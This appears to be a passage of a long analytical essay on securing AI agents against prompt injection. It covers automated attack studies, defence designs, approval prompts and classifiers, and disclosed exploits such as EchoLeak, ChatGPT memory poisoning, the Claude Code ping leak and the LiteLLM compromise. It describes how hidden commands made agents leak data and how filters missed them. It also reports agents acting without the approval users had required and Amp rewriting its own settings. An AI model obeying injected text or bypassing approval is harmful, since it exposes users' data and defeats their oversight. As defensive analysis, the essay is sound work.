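Irarrázaval acknowledged that most attacks were single emails, that a patient attacker who built up a correspondence over 20 messages would be more dangerous, and that a weaker model might well have failed. He still concluded that prompt injection is "not unsolvable". The experiment supports both that conclusion and Willison's caution, because it provides decent evidence that casual attackers now fail against a strong model with clear instructions, but hardly any evidence about skilled attackers.

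### Thousands of versions of one trick

Two studies from November 2026 suggest that the automated attacks developers use for training and testing are often variations on a single idea, as 20 emails from one sender may be.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Both attackers learn by reinforcement, with a reward for each successful attack. PISmith looked much stronger, succeeding 68.75% of the time compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer. It also collected 7,132 working attacks to RL-Hammer's 4,282, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

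The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three new kinds of attack on both copies. The most successful of these attacks worked 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% of the time against the other copy, even though PISmith was the better attacker.

He and his colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. An automated attacker that finds a good trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, can keep earning its reward by rewording it. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. According to Zorz, the developers of RL-Hammer reported that their tool had satisfied this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist that trick but few others.

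The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. The final test had only 40 tasks, so 47.5% and 27.5% represent 19 and 11 failures. If these are treated as two separate samples, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. The researchers had also chosen those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded in them. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried, which helps, but a fair coin tossed four times would come up heads at least three times nearly a third of the time.

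Other results support this. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a study in which researchers trained a model on automatically generated attacks, most of which were built on two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The paper also notes that OpenAI's GPT-Red settled into a narrow range of strategies when it trained against a single defender. After Anthropic trained early versions of a model to recognise injections in tool results, it found that they became more likely to follow commands hidden in text the user had pasted in.

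For anyone reading a success rate, the trouble is that it counts how often an attacker got through and not in how many ways. Let C be the set of all techniques for building an injection, and let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which the model survives an attacker who uses only technique c. A competent attacker will choose the technique that works best, so the survival rate that matters is the lowest one. A test that covers only some of the techniques, S, measures

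min of R(c) over S ≥ min of R(c) over C

and it overstates the model's security unless S happens to include the weakest point.

A measured attack rate can greatly understate an agent's vulnerability. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, in which the injection imitates the structure of a conversation, the model survived in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker had apparently not explored that technique thoroughly, so the 60% partly reflected how it chose what to try.

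They therefore propose publishing the share of known techniques that succeeded at least once alongside the success rate. Their tool tries a catalogue of 132 variants, then reworks the ones that fail. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, it made more than 90% of the catalogue's broader techniques work, while no other attacker they ran exceeded 65%. The two measures can rank attackers in opposite orders. In one comparison they cite, a search that kept exploiting what already worked succeeded more often than one that kept exploring (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81).

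A coverage figure would make it harder to present 7,000 rewordings as 7,000 different attacks, but it would leave out any technique missing from the catalogue. Damianakis and Psounis also tested the variants one at a time, although real injections usually combine several.

He and colleagues designed PIPETTE to discourage repetition by giving the attacking model an extra reward for successes that its earlier tricks can't explain. Standard fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against agents trained on the results. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. This is a good result by the field's standards, but a company could truthfully advertise the same agent with either number.

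### From a rate to a number of victims

A rate of 0.2% sounds small until someone multiplies it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 million people have agents and that on a given day one agent in a hundred reads a hostile text. That makes a million exposures a day, and the expected number of successful attacks is

1,000,000 × p

Even on the most generous reading, Irarrázaval's experiment can't rule out a success rate of 0.05%, which would mean 500 successful attacks a day. The single-attempt rate for Opus 5 would mean 2,000 a day, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol would mean 31,000. Unlike the formula for repeated attempts, this multiplication doesn't require the exposures to be independent, because clustering doesn't change the average number of successes.

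The successful attacks would probably come in clusters, because many of the million texts would be copies of the same attack. Each attack would either fail almost everywhere or work on a large share of the agents that read it. If all the texts read on one day had already worked on the model once, and they worked again half the time, as the successful attacks on Claude and GPT models did in the Arena, there would be 500,000 victims. On most other days there might be hardly any, so planning for 2,000 a day would not prepare a developer for either kind of day.

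The higher figure is almost certainly too high for a real attack on that scale. Participants in the Arena wrote each text for a particular conversation that they could read in advance, while an attacker who posts something on a public page doesn't know what the agents that read it are doing. One family of attacks did work in 21 scenarios, but each copy needed small changes. The developer might also notice the first few hundred cases and block the text. Published success rates don't include any of these corrections, or the number of hostile texts that agents encounter in practice.

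Success rates are most useful for comparing models when everything else stays the same. When the success rate within 15 attempts on one benchmark falls from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, the newer model is very likely harder to attack in those ways. A rate also shows roughly how many tries an attacker needs. At 0.5% per try, finding a working attack takes about 200 tries on average, which may be enough protection for a shopping agent with a low spending limit.

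The owner of an agent with access to her tax documents needs to know whether a determined attacker can find any way through. Testers can confirm that a way exists by finding one, but they can't rule it out, however many of their attacks fail. Nasr and colleagues say that the most a test can do in a defence's favour is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A developer can make that result more convincing by giving skilled people full details of the defence, plenty of attempts and a large prize, and by publishing how many attempts they had. Even then, the result covers only the attacks tried at the time.

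Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar defences out of their experiments. In these designs, the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside text, so in most of the study's scenarios the attack was certain to fail and there was no rate to measure. The researchers didn't consider these designs a complete solution, because the designs suit only a limited range of tasks and noticeably reduce what the agent can do.

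## Whether a secure design leaves the agent useful

An agent that refuses every request can't be tricked into leaking a document, so a security score means little unless the tester also measures how much work the agent still completes. The designs with the strongest claims to security set the agent's plan in advance or check each action against a policy, and both methods can prevent the agent from doing ordinary tasks.

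### Rules for a job that changes with every request

Unlike a phone app, an agent gets a new job with each request, so any fixed rule will block some legitimate actions and allow some harmful ones. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* shows this with a rule that CaMeL used for bank payments on AgentDojo. Roughly, the rule allows a payment only if the user named the recipient and the recipient is allowed to see all the payment details. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the recipient's details came from the email, not the user. But if the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers, and it looks up the price on a web page where an attacker has planted a higher one, the rule allows the payment because it doesn't check where the amount came from.

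The problem is worse when the user doesn't specify how to do the task. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to fix whatever a bug report describes. Anyone can file a report on a public project, and this one includes steps for reproducing the bug, one of which is to download and run a test program. Legitimate reports contain steps like this too, and unless the agent follows them, it may be unable to tell whether its fix works.

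| Policy | If the report is honest | If the report is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Never run code from the internet | The agent can't reproduce the bug and has to guess at a fix | The attack fails |
| Run whatever the report calls for | The agent fixes the bug | The program steals the developer's passwords or alters the project |
| Ask the developer first | The agent fixes the bug after an interruption | The result depends on whether the developer spots the danger |

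A more detailed policy doesn't remove the problem, because the developer often can't know the details at the start. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* describes an agent investigating why a service keeps crashing. The evidence turns out to be in a log on the live system, which the original policy didn't cover, and only the log shows which files the agent needs next. So the policy has to grow during the task, in response to text that an attacker may have influenced.

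Users also want different limits on what their agents can do. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. It would be too strict for a customer of a specialist travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number. They reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions. None fully had the three qualities they were looking for: little effort for the user, rules with a formal basis, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

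Having a language model write the rules saves effort but leaves gaps. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, cite a system whose automatically generated rules covered only 71% of the necessary restrictions. They found that commercial products mostly let users write their rules in a plain-English file that the agent reads. The agent enforces these rules on itself, so an injection that takes over the agent also controls their enforcement.

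### Separating the planner from the executor

Companies have long had one employee request a large payment and another approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this principle to an agent that runs commands on a computer. A planner proposes an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor carries out only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the records afterwards. The gate is ordinary software with 17 rules, and the agent can't alter it. Each approval works once and applies only to the exact file contents the gate checked, so an agent can't get approval for a harmless script and then swap in another.

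Jing tested the design on 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks and 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action. The attacks start from a harmful command the agent has already produced, so the results measure how well the software contains a hijacked agent, not how often an injection hijacks one.

| Protection | Disguised attacks allowed | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
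| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and the operating system's sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox caused all the loss of usefulness from refused tasks, but it also provided much of the final gain in security. The 11.1% represents six tasks that the gate had approved but the sandbox refused, because the sandbox let the agent write to fewer places. Jing attributes this to a mismatch between the two sets of limits, so a better configuration might avoid some of the refusals.

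The figures in the last row come partly from a simulation. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could test it took effect. That is almost the same rate, but they weren't the five the simulation had predicted. The study is also a preprint by one independent researcher using one Windows computer. Its most widely applicable result may be that testing found four faults in the software that reviewing the design missed. One fault made the gate reject certain valid requests every time, which looked like strictness.

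Jing also tried an easier alternative, telling a model to require approval before any dangerous action. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each judged 150 cases five times. By Jing's count, they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous actions and 94.7% of the disguised ones.

Those percentages are weaker evidence against relying on instructions than they seem. Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, because an unsupervised agent might approve its own request. But the instructions told the models to ask, so a model that followed them could be marked as failing. GPT-6 Astra "permitted" every dangerous action by this count, although it asked for confirmation in about a third of all its calls. Better evidence is that the models are less consistent than the gate, which always gives the same answer to the same case. Even with the setting meant to minimise randomness,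 all five of a model's answers to the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

### Blocked attacks and finished tasks

Other studies in 2026 found a larger loss of usefulness. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce the number of tasks completed on AgentDojo by up to 30%. AgentDojo suits such designs because, according to *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or policy along the way.

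*AgentDyn* (2026) set harder tasks in which the agent has to respond to what it finds, including helpful instructions from outside sources. Nearly all the defences that had looked almost perfect on earlier tests struggled. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted *AgentDyn*'s 60 tasks by how much the user had specified and found that 42 left open either the action or some of its details. It reports that no attacks on CaMeL succeeded in *AgentDyn*, but that CaMeL also completed none of the tasks, whichever model it used. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own tests on these tasks because someone would have had to write extensive policies for each set. A small company is unlikely to do that work for a product if specialists found it too much for an experiment.

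*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared CaMeL with defences that use fewer resources, on a small set of newly generated cases. One of those defences, PromptArmor, uses a language model to find and remove injected commands.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90% |
| A DeBERTa classifier | 7.5% | 40% |

Without any defence, 17.5% of attacks succeeded. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL let through one attack and PromptArmor three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in completed tasks is too large to be explained that way. On these numbers, most buyers would choose PromptArmor. But PromptArmor relies on a model to recognise attacks, and Nasr and colleagues broke several filters that had looked as good.

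Moving security outside the model doesn't guarantee a gain either. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control and Progent, a system in which developers write rules for each tool. Neither clearly reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, yet Progent cut the rate of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with figures. The researchers adapted both systems themselves for agents that type commands into a computer, and they don't extend their conclusion to other versions. Their results do show that a design poorly suited to a job can make an agent much less useful while adding little security.

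Defences inside the model make it handle text less faithfully, and most security tests don't measure this. If a user asks for a translation of a contract that tells the tenant to send a signed copy to the landlord, the model should translate that sentence without obeying it or leaving it out. A model that left it out would still get full marks on most security tests. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built 1,168 examples that distinguish these outcomes and tested 48 combinations of models and defences. No combination did well at both resisting injections and handling the text faithfully. The most secure defences resisted 99.3% of injections but handled the text faithfully only 71% to 74% of the time. The most faithful model did so 96.5% of the time but resisted fewer than half of the injections.

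Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, think that the usual comparison is unfair to secure designs. They define

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k human approvals / all tasks

Earlier studies tested secure agents with nobody available to approve blocked actions, and compared them with unprotected agents that could do anything, as if a person had approved every step. Real products usually require approval before a consequential action, so a fair comparison counts how many approvals each design needs. On the AgentDojo benchmark, simple labels on data reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

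PRUDENTIA, an agent built on FIDES, can see the policies it has to follow. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can vouch for the email once instead of answering ten prompts. PRUDENTIA needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than existing designs. However, the decision to vouch for the email matters more than any of the ten approvals it replaces, because the user also vouches for any command hidden in the email.

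### What people do with approval prompts

Asking a person to approve the agent's actions may not resolve the dilemma over the bug report. A person can judge a case that no rule anticipated, but the best data on how people use approval, which come from Anthropic, are discouraging. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a later figure of 97%.

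A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them. The experiment in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands is better evidence, and it also shows the effect of repetition. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands however long the session had lasted. (The testers had none of their own work at risk, which may have made them less careful.)

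People do reject requests that they understand. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that users would give more attention to a few questions about the whole task than to hundreds about single commands.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had not approved the agent's actions individually. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for instance by showing a routine-looking command to run a script but not what the script would do.

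Auto mode hands most of these decisions to a classifier, which faces the same trade-off. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier's quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first one flags, reduced the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic shipped the two-stage version and acknowledged that the change was "arguably a regression" for someone who had been approving every action carefully.

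### What the companies ship

No mainstream agent used CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern by August 2026, according to an SC Media article by an employee of the security company Sophos. Its examples are Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. CaMeL came from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Microsoft, so by that account neither company had used its own researchers' design in its coding agent.

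Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 commercial agents in April 2026 and found much the same. Sixteen let users limit where the agent could work, 15 asked for approval during a task, and 14 let users write rules. None asked users to label data as trusted or untrusted, although eight of the research papers in the survey proposed it. This count might miss a product that labelled data without showing users the labels.

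Most of what the large companies ship relies on people, classifiers or sandboxes. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot Chat lets its agent read freely but asks the user before other actions, according to Kolluri and colleagues. Claude Code has a sandbox that the operating system enforces, but users have to turn it on. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of Claude Code's individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same for most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI's Codex runs in a container without network access, according to Wang and colleagues, and offers its own automatic reviewer.

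Michael and Roesner tried five products from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. ChatGPT asked for approval every time it took an action covered by a permission, and they found no way to grant it in advance. But in ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, they couldn't set any permissions, and the agent opened Gmail without the approval it needed elsewhere. The Claude chatbot once created a draft email without asking, even though they had chosen "Needs approval". Users of these products could therefore believe they had more control than they did.

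Data labels would be a natural way to limit what information a browser agent may carry from one site to another. The closest feature in OpenAI's Atlas browser is its logged out mode, which doesn't control what happens to private data when the user logs in.

Auto mode uses one idea from the structural designs. Anthropic removes all tool results from the session record before the classifier processes it, so text on a hostile web page can't reach the classifier directly. The classifier evaluates only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. An attacker can still try to make the agent propose an action that looks like what the user wanted.

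In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded, so the models' own resistance accounted for nearly all of the result. The reviewer mattered more in Codex, where it reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Figures like these weaken the commercial case for CaMeL, since a company can show that very few attacks succeed without giving up tasks, even if it can't guarantee security.

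### Why so few products use these designs

Low adoption may mean that the designs sacrifice too much usefulness or take too much work. An agent that completes 27.5% of its tasks would struggle to find customers however secure it was. Even an ordinary sandbox takes work. Anthropic says that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Wang and colleagues add that companies have independently settled on human involvement, and the researchers take this as a sign that it works better than the automated alternatives. Anthropic's experiment counts against that inference, and companies may have settled on approval prompts because they are easy to build.

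The other explanation is that buyers can't see security and so don't pay for it. A customer notices within a day that an agent refuses jobs or asks too many questions, but she may never learn that it would have resisted an attack. Wang and colleagues say that users can't tell when a safeguard working out of sight has helped them but do notice when it blocks something legitimate, so they may come to trust the product less. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by saying that its business users ship about 25% more code changes with it, and it has stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing the classifier needs. But it also advertises its results against Codex, which would be pointless if no buyers cared about security.

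Safeguards that do little to limit an agent help to separate the two explanations. One is credential isolation, which the SC Media article recommends. It keeps passwords out of the agent's context by having the agent ask for a tool by name while a separate program adds the password. This barely limits what the agent can do, though a hijacked agent might still direct the request to an attacker's server. A stricter version, in which the agent can't choose the address either, would prevent that, but the article's author found no project that fully provides it. The author also says that most agents come with some kind of sandbox, but most leave it off by default.

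The loss of usefulness explains well why no general-purpose assistant runs on CaMeL. It explains less well why companies leave less restrictive protections switched off or don't build them. That is probably partly because security is invisible. Web developers were also slow to adopt parameterised queries, even though these didn't limit what a website could do.

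## What attacks on deployed agents have shown

Buyers might care more about security if they often heard of people losing money or data through an agent, but most published attacks on agents come from researchers. They break into a product to demonstrate a flaw, report it to the maker, and usually publish after it is fixed. Their work proves that the flaw existed, but not that a criminal ever used it. Criminals have attacked the software that agents depend on, but the most serious of these attacks, in March 2026, seems not to have involved fooling a model.

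### Four flaws in widely used products

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the company's emails and documents. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An outsider only had to send an employee an email with a hidden command. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, obeyed the command and put private data into the address of an image. The employee's browser then requested the image, which sent the data to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

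Microsoft used a classifier to detect injections in incoming content, but the email read like a message to a person and got past it. To stop data from leaking out, Microsoft also let Copilot's page load images only from approved addresses, but these included a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other sites. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an earlier attack on Copilot, from 2024, that required the user to click a link containing the stolen data.

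ChatGPT can store facts about a user and consult them in later conversations. In 2024 Johann Rehberger, the researcher who warned about the normalization of deviance, showed that a hostile document or website could make the ChatGPT app for Mac computers store a command there. From then on the app sent all the user's conversations to the attacker's server, again through the address of an invisible image. Starting a new conversation didn't help, because ChatGPT consulted the stored command there too. OpenAI stopped the app from sending data out this way by blocking the images, but Rehberger pointed out that a web page could still plant false memories.

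Claude Code asked for its user's approval before running most commands that could contact an unknown server, but not before running `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. `ping` first looks up the other computer's name, and Rehberger found that this lookup could carry stolen data. An injection hidden in a code file could therefore make the agent read a developer's secret keys and send them out without the developer's approval. Anthropic fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-55284, by narrowing the list of commands that needed no approval.

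Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also had a list of commands that the agent could run without asking. One was `git branch`, which normally shows the versions of a project that a programmer is working on. What the command does depends partly on settings in the environment where it runs, and an attacker could change those settings so that it ran a program of his choice. Help Net Security notes that the list made the attack (CVE-2026-22708) easier by automatically approving the commands the attacker needed. Cursor has since released a fix.

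In each product, the attacker exploited something the developer had chosen to trust, whether an address, a store of memories or a command. These cases are awkward for the view that security should come from outside the model, since three of the four trusted things were on lists that ordinary software enforced, and the software consistently let the attacks through. Supporters of that view can reply that the lists approved things by name when they should have limited what those things could do, and that this kind of mistake stays fixed. Once `ping` requires approval, an attacker can't get around the rule by rewording his injection, though he can look for another command that the developer forgot to restrict.

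### Eleven attacks and the principles they broke

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks, including those on ChatGPT's memory and Claude Code, and the older one on Copilot. The table lists the principles each attack broke, according to the paper's summary.

| Product or attack | What the attacker achieved | Principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message made Copilot hide private data in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
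| ChatGPT's memory | A web page planted a lasting command to send out conversations | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| Claude Code | A code file made the agent leak keys through an approved command | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin, a coding agent | A web page made it put all its files on the public internet | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin again | Hostile text made it send out stored secrets | Least privilege, information flow |
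| Amp, a coding agent | It changed its own settings file and then ran the attacker's commands | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek's chatbot | An uploaded file led to the theft of the user's login | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output contained control codes that the user's command window obeyed | Complete mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator, a browser agent | It copied personal details from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Information flow, human error |
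| Cursor AgentFlayer | A ticket in a bug-tracking system made the agent leak files | Least privilege, information flow |
| AI ClickFix | A web page talked an agent into pasting a hostile command into a terminal | Least privilege, information flow, human error |

All eleven attacks broke the rule on information flow, but the rule is so broad that almost any successful injection would break it. The paper applies it both to private data that gets out and to hostile text that reaches a place where it can do harm. Deciding which principles an attack broke also takes judgement. The paper's discussion of ChatGPT's memory includes least privilege as well as the two principles listed in its summary, and its discussion of AgentFlayer names four principles where the summary lists two.

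The paper calls the attacks representative, but ten of the eleven come from Rehberger's blog, Embrace the Red, which the paper also lists as an affiliation. Rehberger specialises in getting data out of agents, so the sample probably overrepresents that kind of attack. All eleven were attacks on real products, which makes them better evidence than attacks on a simulated inbox. The paper doesn't report that criminals used any of them.

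The paper's abstract says it discusses how the principles "could have prevented these attacks". Its conclusion postulates that separating instructions from data, writing policies that software can verify, and controlling the flow of information would eliminate a large share of attacks. The paper argues for this claim without testing it. Nobody rebuilt the eleven products with these mechanisms and attacked them again.

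For some of the attacks, the argument is nearly as convincing as a test. If Amp can't write to its own settings file, it can't use that file to approve the attacker's commands. The attack on AgentFlayer's victims worked only if a developer had turned off the approval prompts, so the product already had a partial defence. Other cases are much less clear. For Copilot, the paper recommends cleaning up links and asking for approval whenever the assistant touches sensitive data, but acknowledges that these measures give incomplete protection. An office assistant touches sensitive data in most of its work, so its user would soon be approving prompts without reading them.

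For ChatGPT Operator, the paper rejects asking users to approve every page the agent visits, because they lack the expertise or the patience. It would prefer a sandbox or labels on data, but says nobody yet knows how to build such a control for these models. The paper is therefore claiming only that a principle would have stopped the attack if someone had known how to apply it. A fair test would install the controls in a working product, have attackers who know how they work try to defeat them, and count how many ordinary tasks the product still completes.

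### How criminals got into LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free program that lets other software send requests to many companies' models in the same format. Several popular toolkits for building agents depend on it. Whoever controls LiteLLM can reach the API keys that thousands of programs use to access models, and often much else on the same machines.

The route to it probably began with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known weaknesses. Like many projects, Trivy used automated jobs on GitHub, where it keeps its code. One of these jobs ran code from changes proposed by strangers and had access to the project's secrets, which made it a confused deputy in ordinary software. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) reports that an attacker used the job to steal a powerful access token on 27 February 2026. Proulx works for Boost Security, whose scanner had flagged the faulty job the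 previous November.

Aqua Security changed its credentials after the theft but missed some, and the attackers used those to keep their access, according to the company's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). On 19 March they released a poisoned version of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a related tool to malicious code. More than 10,000 automated jobs on GitHub referred to that tool. The malicious code stole passwords and keys, then ran the normal security scan, so the user saw the expected result.

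Five days later, someone used LiteLLM's credentials to publish two malicious versions of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python code. Both stole credentials. The second ran whenever a machine where it was installed started any Python program, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

Accounts differ on how long the compromised versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, and the company's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff, later repeated that figure in *Security Townhall Updates*. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says about three hours. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) reports Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Help Net Security reports "nearly 47,000" downloads in three hours, which seems to combine Hnyk's count with the longer period.

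PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) is the account most likely to be right, since PyPI itself withdrew the files. According to the report, the files were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes and were downloaded more than 119,000 times. They were uploaded at 10:39 UTC, and LiteLLM's account implies that they were gone by about 11:20. But according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, a researcher posted a public warning at 11:48, and the files were still available an hour later.

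These figures don't measure the number of victims, because companies' build systems download the same package repeatedly, often onto temporary machines with little worth stealing. But a single download could also have exposed an entire company's keys.

The damage to LiteLLM's own maker is better documented. Boost Security found that the attackers took over the chief executive's GitHub account, closed the public warning and flooded it with automated comments. They also used the account to make 70 of the company's private repositories public in just over three minutes. Some contained configurations for named business customers, and one contained a private key for creating licences.

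How the attackers obtained LiteLLM's credentials isn't fully settled. PyPI and LiteLLM both point to Trivy, which LiteLLM ran as part of its build process. Boost Security agrees that this is likely but calls it a working hypothesis, because the build records it could inspect show a clean version of Trivy. The poisoned version may have run on a developer's own computer or in another job.

### What the bot did

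Reports from those directly involved don't support Help Net Security's account of the LiteLLM attack, which is based on OWASP's June 2026 report. In that account, an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw stole LiteLLM's publishing token and released the poisoned versions, with no human direction after its launch, and people who downloaded them got the bot too. PyPI and LiteLLM describe a credential-stealing program and mention no bot. Aqua Security attributes the campaign to a criminal group called TeamPCP, whose name appears in the malicious code. Aqua says the name could be a false trail but considers the attribution plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools.

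The bot did exist, and it was active a month earlier. InfoQ (2026) reports that it attacked seven GitHub projects between 21 and 28 February and ran its own code in five of them, including Trivy. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5, but a person could have chosen the targets. Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* links the campaign to a disposable account that had tried the same technique on a test project a month before.

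The bot's clearest connection to the later attacks is a small detail in some branch names. On 28 February, the day after the theft from Trivy, Trivy's own service account created branches named with the pair of emoji that hackerbot-claw used in its proposals. Proulx takes this as proof that the stolen token was being tested as part of the bot's campaign. He and Aqua Security treat the intruders of February and March as the same, but their reports contain no evidence that the bot published anything on PyPI. Boost Security's evidence suggests that people were in charge by then, since members of a TeamPCP chat group announced a large attack shortly beforehand and the attackers left taunts on the pages they defaced.

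The same reports don't mention prompt injection as a step in the theft from Trivy or LiteLLM, but it appears twice elsewhere in the campaign. Bastion's *HackerBot-Claw and the Rise of AI Agent Supply Chain Attacks* says one of the bot's seven attacks was an injection aimed at a Claude model, which recognised it and refused. Robert, a blogger who investigated the Trivy breach, describes a rogue version of Trivy's code editor extension that contained prompts for any AI agent on the developer's machine. One version told the agent to write up what it found and upload the report under a particular name. The extension was available for about 34 hours, and Robert says no public collection with that name exists. The injection may have failed every time, although the uploads could have been private or since deleted.

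This makes the LiteLLM attack a poor example of prompt injection, but it still matters for security by design. A developer who puts a reference monitor around a model usually has to run it with other people's code. If that code is malicious, it is already inside the trusted computing base and can steal keys without sending the monitor a request. An agent would have lost its keys in this attack even if its model had perfectly separated instructions from data.

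The remedies are familiar. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were safe because it specified the exact version of every component. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations took the newest version, and Hnyk found that of 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, 88% had no version limit that would have kept out the poisoned versions. PyPI also advises developers to make their tools ignore any release less than about three days old. That delay would have kept out the poisoned versions, because volunteers and PyPI's staff caught them within hours, but it also holds back urgent repairs unless the developer makes an exception for them. LiteLLM has since stopped using long-lived publishing tokens, which a thief can keep and use later.

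Attackers have also targeted agents' tools. Many tools connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that lets developers add tools made by others. Help Net Security reports that the maker of postmark-mcp, the first malicious tool of this kind found in the wild, released fifteen clean versions before adding one line of code that sent data to an outsider. This attack didn't require tricking a model either, because the user had installed the tool and given it permission to do its work.

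### Counting attacks in the wild

OWASP's June report also counts published security advisories, which are notices about flaws in a product. Among the agent projects it tracks, the workflow tool n8n had 57, Claude Code 22 and AutoGPT 15. These counts depend on how many people look for flaws and how openly the maker reports them, so a product with two advisories may be much less safe than one with 22. They also don't show whether anyone used the flaws in an attack.

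There is less evidence about what attackers are attempting. Google reportedly found that malicious injections on public web pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would roughly triple in a year, but three months is a short period, and we can't tell from a percentage how many such pages there are or whether agents read them. Use of agents may also be growing faster than the number of injections, judging by the growth of Codex. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection by August.

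These counts are hard to turn into a number of victims. Suppose that agents read hostile text H times in a year, that a share p of those injections succeed, and that someone notices and reports a share d of the successes. Then

thefts on record = H × p × d

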